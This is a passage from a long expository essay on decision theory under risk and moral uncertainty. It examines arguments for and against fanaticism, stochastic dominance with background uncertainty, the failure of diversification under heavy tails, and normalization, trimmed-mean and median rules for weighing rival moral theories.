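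Wilkinson's Indology objection applies even to theories that respect background independence. Suppose that, under a non-fanatical theory, a one-in-a-million chance of a prize is no better than saving one life for sure, however large the prize. Suppose also that the agent is very unsure how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilization contained, which historians know less about than ancient Egypt. The total value of the world includes that unknown amount whatever the agent chooses.

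If the agent's uncertainty is wide enough, and the prize large enough, the gamble is more likely than the sure gain to bring the total above any given level. The sure gain makes the difference only when the background falls short of that level by less than one life. The gamble succeeds only one time in a million, but it can then make up a much larger shortfall. According to a result that Wilkinson cites, a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped distribution with a tail index of 1) is wide enough if its scale is a million lives, which means that half of its probability lies more than a million lives from the centre.

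The gamble is now better because it offers higher chances of good totals. This reasoning relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that even most critics of expected utility accept. But if the agent spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much value it contained, background independence would imply that the gamble was no better than the sure gain, whatever the agent had discovered. So the agent must prefer the gamble now, even though it knows that doing the research would remove this preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

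### Where the supporting principles break down

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the principles behind the distant-galaxy and Indology arguments. The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that an agent can ignore things it can't affect, even when it is uncertain about them. This principle implies more than it appears to, as a small example from Barrett shows. The five columns in the example are equally likely.

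| Number of lives | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure gain and distant lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gamble and distant lives | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The last two rows contain the same numbers, except that the gamble has 1,000 where the sure gain has 5. With the distant lives included, the gamble is clearly better. If the distant lives are irrelevant, the gamble must also be better without them. The guest essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains that the same construction works for any probability of success, however small, if the table has enough columns and the prize is large enough. Separability and stochastic dominance therefore imply fanaticism.

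Russell then showed that these two principles contradict each other when lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Someone tosses a dime until it lands heads, and tosses a penny once. The table shows how many lives each lottery produces if the dime is tossed one, two or three times.

| | Penny heads: 1, 2, 3 tosses | Penny tails: 1, 2, 3 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg lottery | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
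| Lottery X | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Lottery Y | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Two St Petersburg lotteries | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of producing one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. The St Petersburg lottery has the same chances but produces one more life in each case, so it is better than either. By separability, having the St Petersburg lottery both on Earth and in a distant galaxy must be better than having X on Earth and Y in the galaxy. But the two combinations always produce the same number of lives.

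The argument for fanaticism still works if separability applies only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But Russell doubts there is a good reason for this restriction. Separability seemed plausible because distant events shouldn't matter when the agent can't change them, and that reasoning applies to infinite lotteries too.

More seriously, the premises of the Indology argument are inconsistent. Wilkinson's complaint about the research assumes a reflection principle: if one option wouldn't be better than another no matter what the agent learned, it isn't better now. But Russell proved that reflection and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false.

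The proof uses gambles that are better than every one of their possible outcomes. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs call such gambles improper in earlier work on infinite prospects. Imagine two independent St Petersburg games, one of which pays slightly more for the same result. Before either is played, the richer game is better. But once the agent learns the richer game's payout, which is finite, the other game is better if it is still unplayed. The agent can predict this change of preference before it learns the payout.

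Russell and Isaacs also defended reflection by appealing to the value of information. If reflection fails, an agent can do worse by its own standards when it waits for relevant facts and then picks the better option given those facts.

A weaker principle, which covers only a finite number of possible answers, is compatible with fanaticism and even supports it. Russell showed that an agent who accepts this principle along with background independence, stochastic dominance and some technical assumptions must be fanatical about gains, losses or both. For expected utility, this is because only linear and exponential curves respect background independence. A linear curve is unbounded in both directions, and an exponential curve in one. Russell's example is $u(n) = -2^{-n}$, which stays below zero however large the number of happy lives, $n$, becomes. If we extend it to negative $n$, it falls without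 limit, so the agent would accept any finite sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough disaster.

The table compares three ways to assign utility. The last one assigns one bounded utility to the part of the world that the agent can affect and another to the rest of the world, then adds them.

| Principle | Linear, no limits | Bounded function of total value | Two bounded parts |
|---|---|---|---|
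| Known distant events never change a ranking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reflection holds for every question | No | Yes | Yes |
| No gamble is better than each of its outcomes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gains far away can always make up for a loss nearby | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some prize always justifies a slightly lower probability | Yes | No | No |

With two bounded parts, a galaxy can contain so much value that no further improvement there makes up for a serious loss elsewhere. Russell finds all of these positions strange and declines to choose between them. Tarsney has defended another possibility, that the fanatical gamble is neither better nor worse than the safe option, and the two aren't equally good either.

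### Which objections apply to everyone

Barrett defends moderation, meaning any view that rejects fanaticism, partly by arguing that critics treat problems fanatics also face as problems only for moderates. Some objections do apply only to bounded utility. For example, if 1,000 extra lives bring an agent close enough to its maximum utility, it will save 1,000 people for sure rather than take a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Barrett avoids this problem by ignoring very small probabilities instead of limiting utility.

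Barrett responds to the devil's trades by arguing that the line between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. In the same way, each trade can look acceptable even though the last ticket is clearly worse than the first. This explains why no particular refusal seems right, but an agent that won't accept every trade still has to refuse some particular offer, and the vagueness gives the agent no way to choose which one.

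Full separability is a problem for anyone who accepts unbounded value and stochastic dominance, whether or not they are fanatical. Barrett is willing to give up stochastic dominance in some cases so that unaffected events never matter. This is a serious drawback, because it can mean choosing an option with a lower chance of reaching each level of total value.

Fanatics also face a particularly bad money pump. Suppose an agent values money linearly and owns a St Petersburg game. It will pay a small fee to swap that game for an independent St Petersburg game with a dollar added to every prize. If the new game then pays $33, the agent will give up the $33 and any finite sum on top of it to get its original, still unplayed game back. The same happens whatever the new game pays, so the agent always ends up paying for a game it could have kept for free.

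Agents that ignore small probabilities are also vulnerable to money pumps, although Barrett thinks theirs are less severe. Expected utility theory with a bounded utility function avoids both kinds of money pump, which is its main advantage as a theory of rational choice.

Barrett's arguments make it hard to defend fanaticism as the more consistent view. But they don't refute it, because his verdict also depends on the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, and Wilkinson gives some reason to distrust that intuition.

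### From uncertain facts to uncertain goals

These arguments mostly concern an agent that knows what is valuable and is unsure what will happen. Beckstead and Thomas extend the problem to an agent that is unsure what is valuable, without assuming any shared scale. They make three assumptions:

- Each goal hypothesis ranks lotteries by expected utility, with its own function $u_i$.
- The agent's overall preferences also follow expected utility, with some function $u$.
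- If every hypothesis ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the agent. If one of them also ranks it strictly higher, so does the agent.

A theorem that John Harsanyi proved for groups of people then implies that

$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots + \alpha_n u_n, \quad \text{with every } \alpha_i > 0.$$

If any $u_i$ has no upper limit, neither does $u$, except in unusual cases where the hypotheses cancel out. An agent with any credence in a fanatical goal must therefore be fanatical itself.

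The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which would reflect any shared scale between the goals. A goal that is linear in lives overrides a bounded one once enough lives are at stake, as the total view does in population ethics, but the weights determine how many lives that takes.

Outer curvature can avoid this conclusion only by violating one of the assumptions. Suppose every goal hypothesis is linear in lives and the agent applies $x/(100+x)$ to the value of each final outcome. The agent will choose 100 lives for sure over a 50% chance of 1,000, even though every hypothesis ranks the gamble higher.

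The agent could instead calculate each option's expected value under each hypothesis and apply the curve to the result. It then agrees with any ranking that all the hypotheses share, but its own preferences no longer follow expected utility. Suppose two goals have equal credence. One project is worth 100 under the first goal and nothing under the second, and another is worth nothing under the first and 100 under the second. Each project scores 0.25, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 0.33, whereas expected utility implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is no better than either.

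Reflection also applies without a shared scale, at least when the agent asks which of its goal hypotheses is correct. If one option isn't better than another under any hypothesis, it shouldn't be better overall. This only requires each hypothesis to rank the options.

The devil's trades apply directly when all the prizes belong to one goal and the probabilities concern facts. If each trade moves to a different goal, with lower credence and ten times the stakes, then "ten times" has a meaning only if the goals share a common scale of value. Stochastic dominance across goals also requires a common scale, because it compares outcomes under different hypotheses about the goal. So does a St Petersburg gamble whose prizes come from different goals.

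The Egyptology objection becomes more serious when an agent with outer curvature is uncertain about its goal, because background value then affects how much influence each hypothesis has. Suppose the agent applies $x/(100+x)$ to the total value of a world with 10¹⁰ people and 10¹⁹ insects, each with one unit of welfare. If only people count, giving every person another unit raises utility by about 5 × 10⁻⁹. If insects count as well, giving every insect another unit raises it by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, because the existing insects already bring utility much closer to its ceiling of 1. If the agent applied the curve only to the value each project adds, both gains would be close to 1.

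## What follows without choosing any particular utility curve?

Every utility curve so far has some implausible consequence, and people may never agree on which one an agent should use. But some choices are the same under all of them. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the second ticket, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads. The second has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying at least $2.

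Option $A$ stochastically dominates option $B$ if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level:

$$P(A \ge x) \ge P(B \ge x) \text{ for every } x, \text{ and } P(A \ge x) > P(B \ge x) \text{ for some } x.$$

Option $A$ first-order dominates option $B$ if $A$ is at least as likely as $B$ to reach every level of outcome, and more likely to reach some level. Every increasing utility function then gives $A$ the higher expected utility, as long as the expectations are finite. Weaker versions of dominance also assume risk aversion. If we divide each option into equally likely outcomes and order them from worst to best, $A$'s outcome is at least as good as $B$'s at every position. Conversely, if $B$ is more likely to reach some level, an increasing function that rises steeply enough at that level gives $B$ the higher expected utility, so all increasing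 utility functions rank $A$ above $B$ only if $A$ dominates $B$.

When an agent is uncertain about its goal, no increasing outer curve can reverse a dominance ranking. To use dominance, the agent must be able to rank outcomes across its goal hypotheses on a shared scale, but it doesn't need to know how much better one outcome is than another.

### Dominance as the whole of rational choice

Most decision theorists treat avoiding dominated options as a minimum requirement. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes that it is the only requirement, so an option is permissible whenever no alternative dominates it. Neither this rule nor expected value settles every choice that the other settles.

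| Choice | Expected value | Dominance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for sure, or 9 with a 1% chance of an infinite gain instead | Take the gamble | Either |
| 10 with a 1% chance of an infinite gain instead, or the same with a 10% chance | Either | Take the 10% chance |
| 100 for sure, or a St Petersburg game | Take the game | Either |
| A St Petersburg game, or the same game with every prize raised by 1 | Either | Take the better game |

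The rule also permits every ticket in the devil's trades that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Because it doesn't rank the tickets, it is neither fanatical nor timid.

But the rule seems far too permissive, because it allows an agent to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney answers that real agents are also uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from their choice, and that this uncertainty makes many more options dominated.

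### How background uncertainty extends dominance

Suppose an agent can have a sure gain of $s$ or a gamble that pays $V$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The rest of the world contains an unknown amount of value $B$, which the choice doesn't affect. As in Wilkinson's Indology argument, what counts is how likely each option is to make up the background's shortfall from a given level $x$. For the gamble to dominate, the following must hold at every $x$:

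$$p \, P(x - V \le B < x) \;\ge\; P(x - s \le B < x).$$

Let $B$ have a double-exponential distribution (also called a Laplace distribution), whose density $e^{-|x|/b}/2b$ falls away exponentially on both sides of zero. When $x$ is below zero, both probabilities contain the factor $e^{x/b}/2$, which cancels and leaves

$$p\left(1 - e^{-V/b}\right) \ge 1 - e^{-s/b}.$$

This condition is necessary for dominance. With this background, it is also sufficient when $V > s$, because levels above zero are never less favorable to the gamble.

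The table uses a scale $b$ of 1,000 and a sure gain of 1.

| Chance of winning | Prize needed for equal expected value | Prize needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 105 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 693 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 7,600 |
| 0.0009 | 1,111 | No prize is enough |

When the prize is small compared with $b$, the condition is almost the same as $pV \ge s$, so dominance agrees with expected value. But the left side of the exact condition can never exceed $p$, so no prize is large enough for the gamble to dominate once $p$ is below $1 - e^{-s/b}$, which is about $s/b$, or 0.001 here. Without the background, the gamble would not dominate the sure gain at any probability below 1.

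The condition also limits what an agent must give up for a chance of infinite value. With a scale of 1,000, a 1% chance of an infinite gain dominates only sure gains of up to about 10.

The background's tail shape matters as well as its width. With a normal background, however wide, no gamble with a chance of failure dominates a sure gain. This is because far enough into the left tail, nearly all the probability below $x$ lies within $s$ of $x$, so a larger prize is hardly more useful than a small one.

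*Exceeding Expectations* proves two general results for options with finitely many outcomes. If the background has exponential or heavier tails, the option with the higher expected value dominates once the background is wide enough. But for any given background, an option can't dominate if its advantage depends on a small enough probability, however large the prize.

Tails heavier than exponential don't necessarily make it easier for a gamble to dominate doing nothing. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. A gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life and a chance $p$ of saving 2,000. It has positive expected value when $p$ is above 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only when $p$ is above about 0.0030 with a double-exponential background, or above about 0.0095 with a Cauchy background, which has much heavier tails.

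These results also constrain agents that have a particular utility curve. An agent that applies $v/(100+v)$ or a square root to the total value of the world can't choose a dominated option. If its background uncertainty is wide, it has to act almost as if its utility were linear when the stakes are ordinary. An agent that applies the curve only to the value it adds escapes this constraint, but it may choose an option that is less likely than another to reach any given level of total value.

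### Is the background wide enough?

Tarsney gives three arguments that agents who care about total value should have background uncertainty with exponential or heavier tails. The first is that, with thinner tails, the agent would have to consider one sufficiently extreme total vastly more likely than the next, even though it has no evidence that distinguishes them.

The second argument comes from cosmology. The amount of value in the universe depends partly on the universe's size, which has no known upper limit. Tarsney takes a prior from Vardanyan and colleagues that is uniform over the possible curvatures of a finite universe. This prior makes the density of the volume $V$ proportional to $V^{-5/3}$, so its tail index is 2/3. Measurements can't detect very slight curvature, so they don't make this tail thinner. With an index below 1, the expected total value of the world can be infinite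 or undefined whatever the agent does, but dominance can still rank options because it compares only probabilities.

The third argument appeals to higher-order uncertainty. An agent that is unsure which distribution is right should average over the candidates, and far enough out, the candidate with the heaviest tail makes up nearly all of the average. Any positive credence in a heavy-tailed background therefore gives the agent a heavy-tailed background. This argument is hard to reject, but it establishes only the shape of the tail. The smallest probability at which dominance still applies depends on how wide the distribution is.

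Tarsney suggests that an agent's uncertainty about total value should span at least a billion happy lives. The agent is then permitted to save one life for certain rather than take a gamble with less than about a one-in-a-billion chance of success, almost regardless of how many lives the gamble could save. For example, Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain $10^{52}$ lives. A $10^{-30}$ chance of securing them is worth $10^{22}$ lives in expectation, but the agent could still permissibly save one life instead.

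Tarsney regards an infinite universe as the most serious objection to these arguments, because it isn't clear how to add up value in one. Dominance still gives some guidance there if the agent's options have the same chances of each infinite outcome, because the agent can then ignore those outcomes and compare the rest.

### Facts the agent can't affect

Under this proposal, whether someone must take a risk to save lives can depend on how uncertain they are about distant galaxies, the kind of dependence that Barrett rejects.

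Tarsney defends the dependence with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 years of happy life for sure or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a box will later add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10,000. If the total is negative, he lives that many unhappy years. Methuselah might have chosen the sure option because it guaranteed him 100 happy years, but now it doesn't. His chance of getting at least 100 is 50% with the sure option and 50.16% with the gamble. For any other total, the gamble also gives him a better chance of getting at least that many years.

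This is persuasive for Methuselah, who will live through the total. It is less clear that someone who wants to help others should care about the total in the same way. They may care instead about the difference they make, and the sure option still guarantees a difference of 100 years.

### Silence

The proposal also gives no guidance when neither option dominates. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this absurd and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Below the threshold probability, the agent may refuse the long shot, but it may also give up a sure benefit for a one-in-a-trillion chance, so anyone who thinks fanaticism is irrational will want a stronger rule.

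It may be reasonable for the rule to leave some of these choices open, because people disagree about long shots far more than about ordinary gambles, and the rule is most permissive where they disagree. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) defends a less permissive position, which allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks but excludes the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite.

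Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives a different argument for expected value. All but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to maximize expected value every time if they considered each decision as part of a long series. This argument could apply to separate gambles about facts, but, as with Kelly's rule, repetition doesn't average out uncertainty about the goal.

### When the background depends on the goal

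Tarsney's results require the background to be independent of the value of the gamble's outcome. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may violate this assumption, because the same hypothesis about the goal can determine both.

In the welfare example, the project for people adds $10^{10}$ units for sure, and the project for simple systems adds $10^{30}$ with a probability of 0.001. If the agent's background uncertainty had a scale of $10^{30}$ and were independent of who counts, the threshold probability would be $10^{-20}$. This is far below 0.001, so the project for simple systems would dominate.

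But the background can be that wide only if simple systems count. The agent is 95% confident that only people count. Suppose that, if so, the background is centered on zero with a scale of $10^{11}$. The project for people then raises the chance of reaching a total just above zero by about 4.9 percentage points, or 4.6 after multiplying by the 95% credence. The project for simple systems can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than 0.1 points, because it achieves something only under a hypothesis to which the agent gives 0.1% credence. It therefore doesn't dominate, however high its stakes are.

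The project for simple systems could dominate only if the background's scale were more than about $10^{13}$ even on the assumption that only people count. Vast uncertainty that exists only under an improbable goal's assumptions can't make that goal override a probable one.

### Why spreading heavy-tailed losses can backfire

Dominance can also overturn the usual advice to spread risks. Chen and Wang warn that many familiar results fail, or even reverse, when variables have infinite means. Diversification is an example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent losses, each Pareto with a tail index of 1 and a minimum of 1. A single loss exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$. For their average, direct integration gives

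$$P\left(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} > x\right) = \frac{1}{x} + \frac{\ln(2x-1)}{2x^2} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1.$$

The second term is positive for every $x$ above 1, so the average is more likely than a single loss to exceed $x$. The chance of losing more than 2 is 64% for the average and 50% for a single loss, and the chance of losing more than 10 is 11.5% for the average and 10% for a single loss. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore prefer one full loss to half of each, whatever their attitude to risk.

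The result also holds for every index below 1. Raising a Pareto variable with index 1 to the power $1/\alpha$ gives a Pareto variable with index $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, this power is a convex function, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. A similar integral proves the result for unequal shares, and adding one loss at a time extends it to any number of losses.

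The effect grows with the number of losses. An average of $n$ losses exceeds a high level mainly when one loss exceeds about $n$ times that level. Each loss is about $n^{\alpha}$ times less likely to do so than to exceed the level itself, but there are $n$ of them, so averaging multiplies the chance of exceeding the level by about $n^{1-\alpha}$. Chen and Wang cite a study of operational losses at banks in which six of eight business lines had an index $\alpha$ below 1. With an index of 0.7, sharing 100 independent losses equally makes an extreme loss about four times as likely for each participant. If the index is above 1, sharing makes extreme losses less likely.

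For gains, the same inequality favors spreading. This can look odd, as in an example that Lauwers and Vallentyne raised against dominance reasoning. Two St Petersburg games are arranged so that exactly one of them pays its minimum of 2. Their average then pays 3 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/4, 9 with probability 1/8, and so on, which is one more than either game pays with the same probability. Tarsney accepts that the average of two such games can be better than either one.

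### Hedging across goals

Rival goals usually aren't independent, since at most one may be correct, but spreading effort can fail for them too. Suppose an agent has to do some amount of activity and can choose among ten kinds. It knows that exactly one kind is seriously wrong, but not which, and has a Pareto prior with index $\alpha$ over how wrong it is. The earlier formulas for dividing effort took each goal's stakes as known, but here the agent has to choose before it learns them.

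If the agent does only one kind, it has a 10% chance of incurring the full loss. If it does a tenth of each, it is certain to incur a tenth of the loss. For any $x$ of at least 1, the chances of losing more than $x$ are

$$\text{one kind: } \tfrac{1}{10}\,x^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{all ten: } (10x)^{-\alpha} = 10^{-\alpha}\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

With a tail index of 0.5, the chance of losing more than 100 is 1% if the agent concentrates and 3.2% if it hedges. Hedging is also more likely to lose more than any smaller amount, so it is worse under every increasing utility function for which expected utility is finite. With a tail index of 2, hedging makes a loss above 100 a tenth as likely as concentrating does.

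If only one of the ten kinds does any good, and the uncertainty is about how much, the same calculation favors hedging when the index is 1 or less. So whether an agent should hedge can depend on whether its heavy-tailed uncertainty is about benefits or harms.

The case against hedging relies on losses having no limit. If no loss can exceed a trillion, the expected loss is finite and the same for both plans. Hedging then carries less risk, so every risk-averse agent prefers to hedge. With an index of 0.5, this cap affects only outcomes with a total probability of one in a million.

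## Can bounding, rescaling or voting stop improbable goals from taking over?

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that the best solution to fanaticism about facts will probably also be the best one for fanaticism about morality. Baker doubts this, partly because an agent that is uncertain about its goal should also be uncertain about the remedy. Several remedies prevent a goal hypothesis with a tiny credence from determining all the agent's choices, but most do so by removing real differences in stakes, and many make the agent act against its own plans.

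### Where to put the ceiling

For outer curvature, Baker uses the curve

$$U(x) = 100 \tanh(x/100),$$

which is nearly straight for small values and levels off at 100 for gains and −100 for losses. This is the curve that, in Baker's earlier example, stopped a fanatical theory with a credence of 0.00001 from deciding the choice.

Baker then applies the same curve to a choice in which both theories are credible and both assign high stakes.

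| | Theory 1 (credence 0.49) | Theory 2 (credence 0.51) | Plain average | Average after the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Second option | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

The curve turns both 100,000 and 10,000 into 100, so the agent follows the slightly more probable theory. The option worth 100,000 seems clearly better, because it has ten times as much at stake and its theory is almost as probable.

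Raising the ceiling to 100,000, and stretching the curve to match, gives the intuitive answer in both examples. But this works only because the fanatical theory's credence is so low. If the credence were 0.001, the ceiling would have to be below 5,000 to stop that theory from deciding the first example, but any ceiling that low makes the agent get the second example wrong.

### Uncertainty about the curve itself

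Baker argues that an agent that takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether, and how strongly, to be risk-averse about moral value. It then has a prior over utility curves as well as goals.

The agent could also average over the curves. In the fanatical example, the linear rule scores the two options at 10 and 15, and the bounded rule scores them at 9.97 and 5. The agent then chooses the first option if it gives the bounded rule slightly more than half of its credence. If the fanatical theory's stakes are a billion instead of a million, the linear rule scores that theory's preferred option at about 10,000, and a credence of one in 2,000 in the linear rule is enough to override the bounded rule. If the stakes are infinite, any positive credence is enough. So the agent can't escape swamping by being fairly confident that it should be risk-averse.

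The same thing can happen even if the agent is certain that there is a ceiling but doesn't know where it is. Suppose each candidate rule counts value in full up to a ceiling $C$ and ignores the rest, and the agent's credences about $C$ follow a Pareto law with index $\alpha$ and a minimum of 1. For $x$ above 1, the average of these rules is

$$E[\min(x, C)] = 1 + \int_1^x c^{-\alpha}\,dc.$$

When $\alpha$ is 2, this equals $2 - 1/x$, which is bounded. When $\alpha$ is 1, it equals $1 + \ln x$, and when $\alpha$ is 1/2, it equals $2\sqrt{x} - 1$. The average of the candidate rules is therefore unbounded when the index $\alpha$ is 1 or less, even though each rule has a ceiling. If the stakes also follow a power law and are independent of the ceiling, expected utility is finite only if the two tail indices sum to more than 1. In the welfare example, where the index of the stakes was about 0.15,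 the agent's credences about the ceiling would need an index above 0.85.

These calculations assume that the agent should average over rules, and Baker points out that nobody yet has a theory of how to settle uncertainty about which rule is right. One possible reply is that no such theory is needed, because an agent ought to follow the true decision theory even when it doesn't know which one that is. Baker calls this view hard externalism about decision theory. It implies that if the true theory is bounded, the agent ought to use it, however much credence it gives to the linear rule.

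This reply blocks the regress, but its defender has to hold that the same decision theory governs uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morality, and that this theory isn't fanatical. The defender must also explain why an agent's moral uncertainty affects what it ought to do while its uncertainty about risk doesn't. Baker cites MacAskill and several co-authors, who argue for the opposite in a related dispute. They hold that an agent torn between two decision theories should sometimes follow the less probable one because more is at stake under it. Even if hard externalism is true, it doesn't help an agent work out where the ceiling is.

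### Giving every theory an equal say

Another approach is to rescale the theories before averaging. Lockhart's rule, described earlier, gives every theory the same gap between its best and worst options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose equalizing the variance instead. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of theory $i$'s values across the options, the agent picks the option with the highest

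$$\sum_i p_i \, \frac{v_i(a)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Amplifying a theory multiplies $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by the same constant, so amplification has no effect. The infinite expectations it caused under a simplicity prior disappear.

The argument for rescaling rests on a principle of "equal say", that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does. The paper's example is an agent that is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which nobody may lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a life equally, plain averaging forbids the agent from lying even to save billions of people.

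Equalizing the theories' ranges doesn't always fix such cases. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Equal ranges make a lie as bad under the ban as going from the best of those outcomes to the worst is under the utilitarian theory, so the agent isn't permitted to lie to a murderer to save its own family.

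Variance depends on all the options, including the ordinary ones. If the ban on lying divides the options evenly into permitted and forbidden, lying scores two standard deviations below not lying. If utilitarian values have a standard deviation of 100 lives, the lie counts as a loss of 200 lives. With 1% credence in the ban, that loss shrinks to about two lives, so the agent may lie to save a family of four.

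But the standard deviation is sensitive to extremes. If one option in a million involves ten billion lives, the standard deviation rises to about ten million lives, and the agent again may not lie to save its family. If the values that a theory assigns to options have a tail index of 2 or less, their standard deviation is infinite, and dividing by it removes the theory's influence. This method can therefore give too little influence to the theory with the heaviest tail, which has too much under plain averaging.

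The agent also has to decide which options to include when rescaling. The narrow version uses only the options available in the current decision, which can produce circular choices. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. When only two options are available, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size under every theory, so the agent picks the one that two of the three theories prefer. It therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

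Narrow rescaling can also depend on options that nobody would choose. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker who is considering four applications and is unsure whether animals count morally.

| Application | Value if all sentient animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
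| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

If the two theories have equal credence and only the first three applications arrive, equal variance favors eradicating the disease. If the rat experiment arrives too, it favors cash for poor communities instead. The experiment is terrible for animals, so it widens the spread of values on the theory that counts them. Rescaling then shrinks that theory's differences between the other applications. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that one can avoid this by calculating the variance only over options that aren't worse than another option on every theory.

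MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a broad version, which uses every decision the agent might face, weighted by the agent's original prior over options. This gives each theory one fixed scale and lets it treat some decisions as more important than others, which allows some swamping. If a theory cares about only a fraction $f$ of options, equal variance makes its stakes there about $1/\sqrt{f}$ standard deviations. A theory with a credence of 0.1% can therefore override a typical rival in about one case in a million, which seems tolerable. But the broad version is hard to apply because the agent must know roughly where an option lies among all possible options.

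Baker's main objection applies to both versions. Consider an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's view that affluent people must give away a lot to prevent suffering, and in Dudeism, which recommends taking it easy. Intuitively, much more is at stake if Singer is right, but rescaling gives the two views equal influence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that one can be unfair to a person but arguably not to a theory, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say tells us anything about how they really compare. Equal say may still be a reasonable rule when no true comparison exists.

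### A plan that is worse under every theory

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, found a problem that doesn't rely on comparisons between theories. The problem would therefore remain even if such comparisons were meaningless, in which case differences in stakes might not matter much.

Suppose an agent gives two theories equal credence and is about to read a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. It doesn't know which one. After reading the argument, the agent will choose between a bold option and a safe one.

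| | Value under theory 1 | Value under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument favors theory 1: bold | 5 | 1 |
| Argument favors theory 1: safe | 4 | 4 |
| Argument favors theory 2: bold | 1 | 5 |
| Argument favors theory 2: safe | 4 | 4 |

With two options, rescaling the theories to equal variance makes the agent follow the more probable theory, so it always takes the bold option. If theory 1 is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favoring it, and the bold plan has an expected value of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$. The safe plan is worth 4. The numbers are the same if theory 2 is true. Before it reads the argument, the agent is therefore certain that its plan is worse than the safe one under whichever theory is correct.

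If the argument shifts credence by $\varepsilon$, the bold plan is worth $3 + 4\varepsilon$, which is less than the safe option's 4 for any shift below one quarter. Plain averaging on a shared scale avoids the problem. With a shift of 0.1, the bold plan averages 3.4 and the safe option 4, so the agent chooses the safe option.

The agent could instead rescale the theories once, over all its plans, before it reads anything, and it would then choose the safe plan. Gustafsson objects that its later choice would depend on options it no longer has, and that one moment would be special for no good reason. The broad version of variance normalization has a similar weakness. Its fixed scales keep the agent consistent, but they come from a prior the agent may have abandoned long ago, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that such a prior should determine what a conscientious agent does now.

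This is a strong argument against both the narrow version and following one's favorite theory. It also suggests that fixed exchange rates between theories are valuable even if somewhat arbitrary.

### Trimmed averages and medians

Statisticians often deal with outliers by discarding extreme values, and Szabo and colleagues do the same with moral theories. Their trimmed-mean rule sorts the theories by the score each gives an option. It drops theories from the bottom of the list as long as their combined credence is at most $k$, does the same at the top, and adds up the remaining scores weighted by credence. Their median rule finds the score with at most half of the credence above it and at most half below. Both rules assume that the theories share a scale.

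Trimming 10% at each end removes the duty-based view, so the robot that plain averaging sent to the collapsed person enters the other room instead. Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is $k'$-fanatical, in their graded sense, exactly when $k'$ is greater than the trimmed credence $k$. The median rule isn't fanatical at any level below one half.

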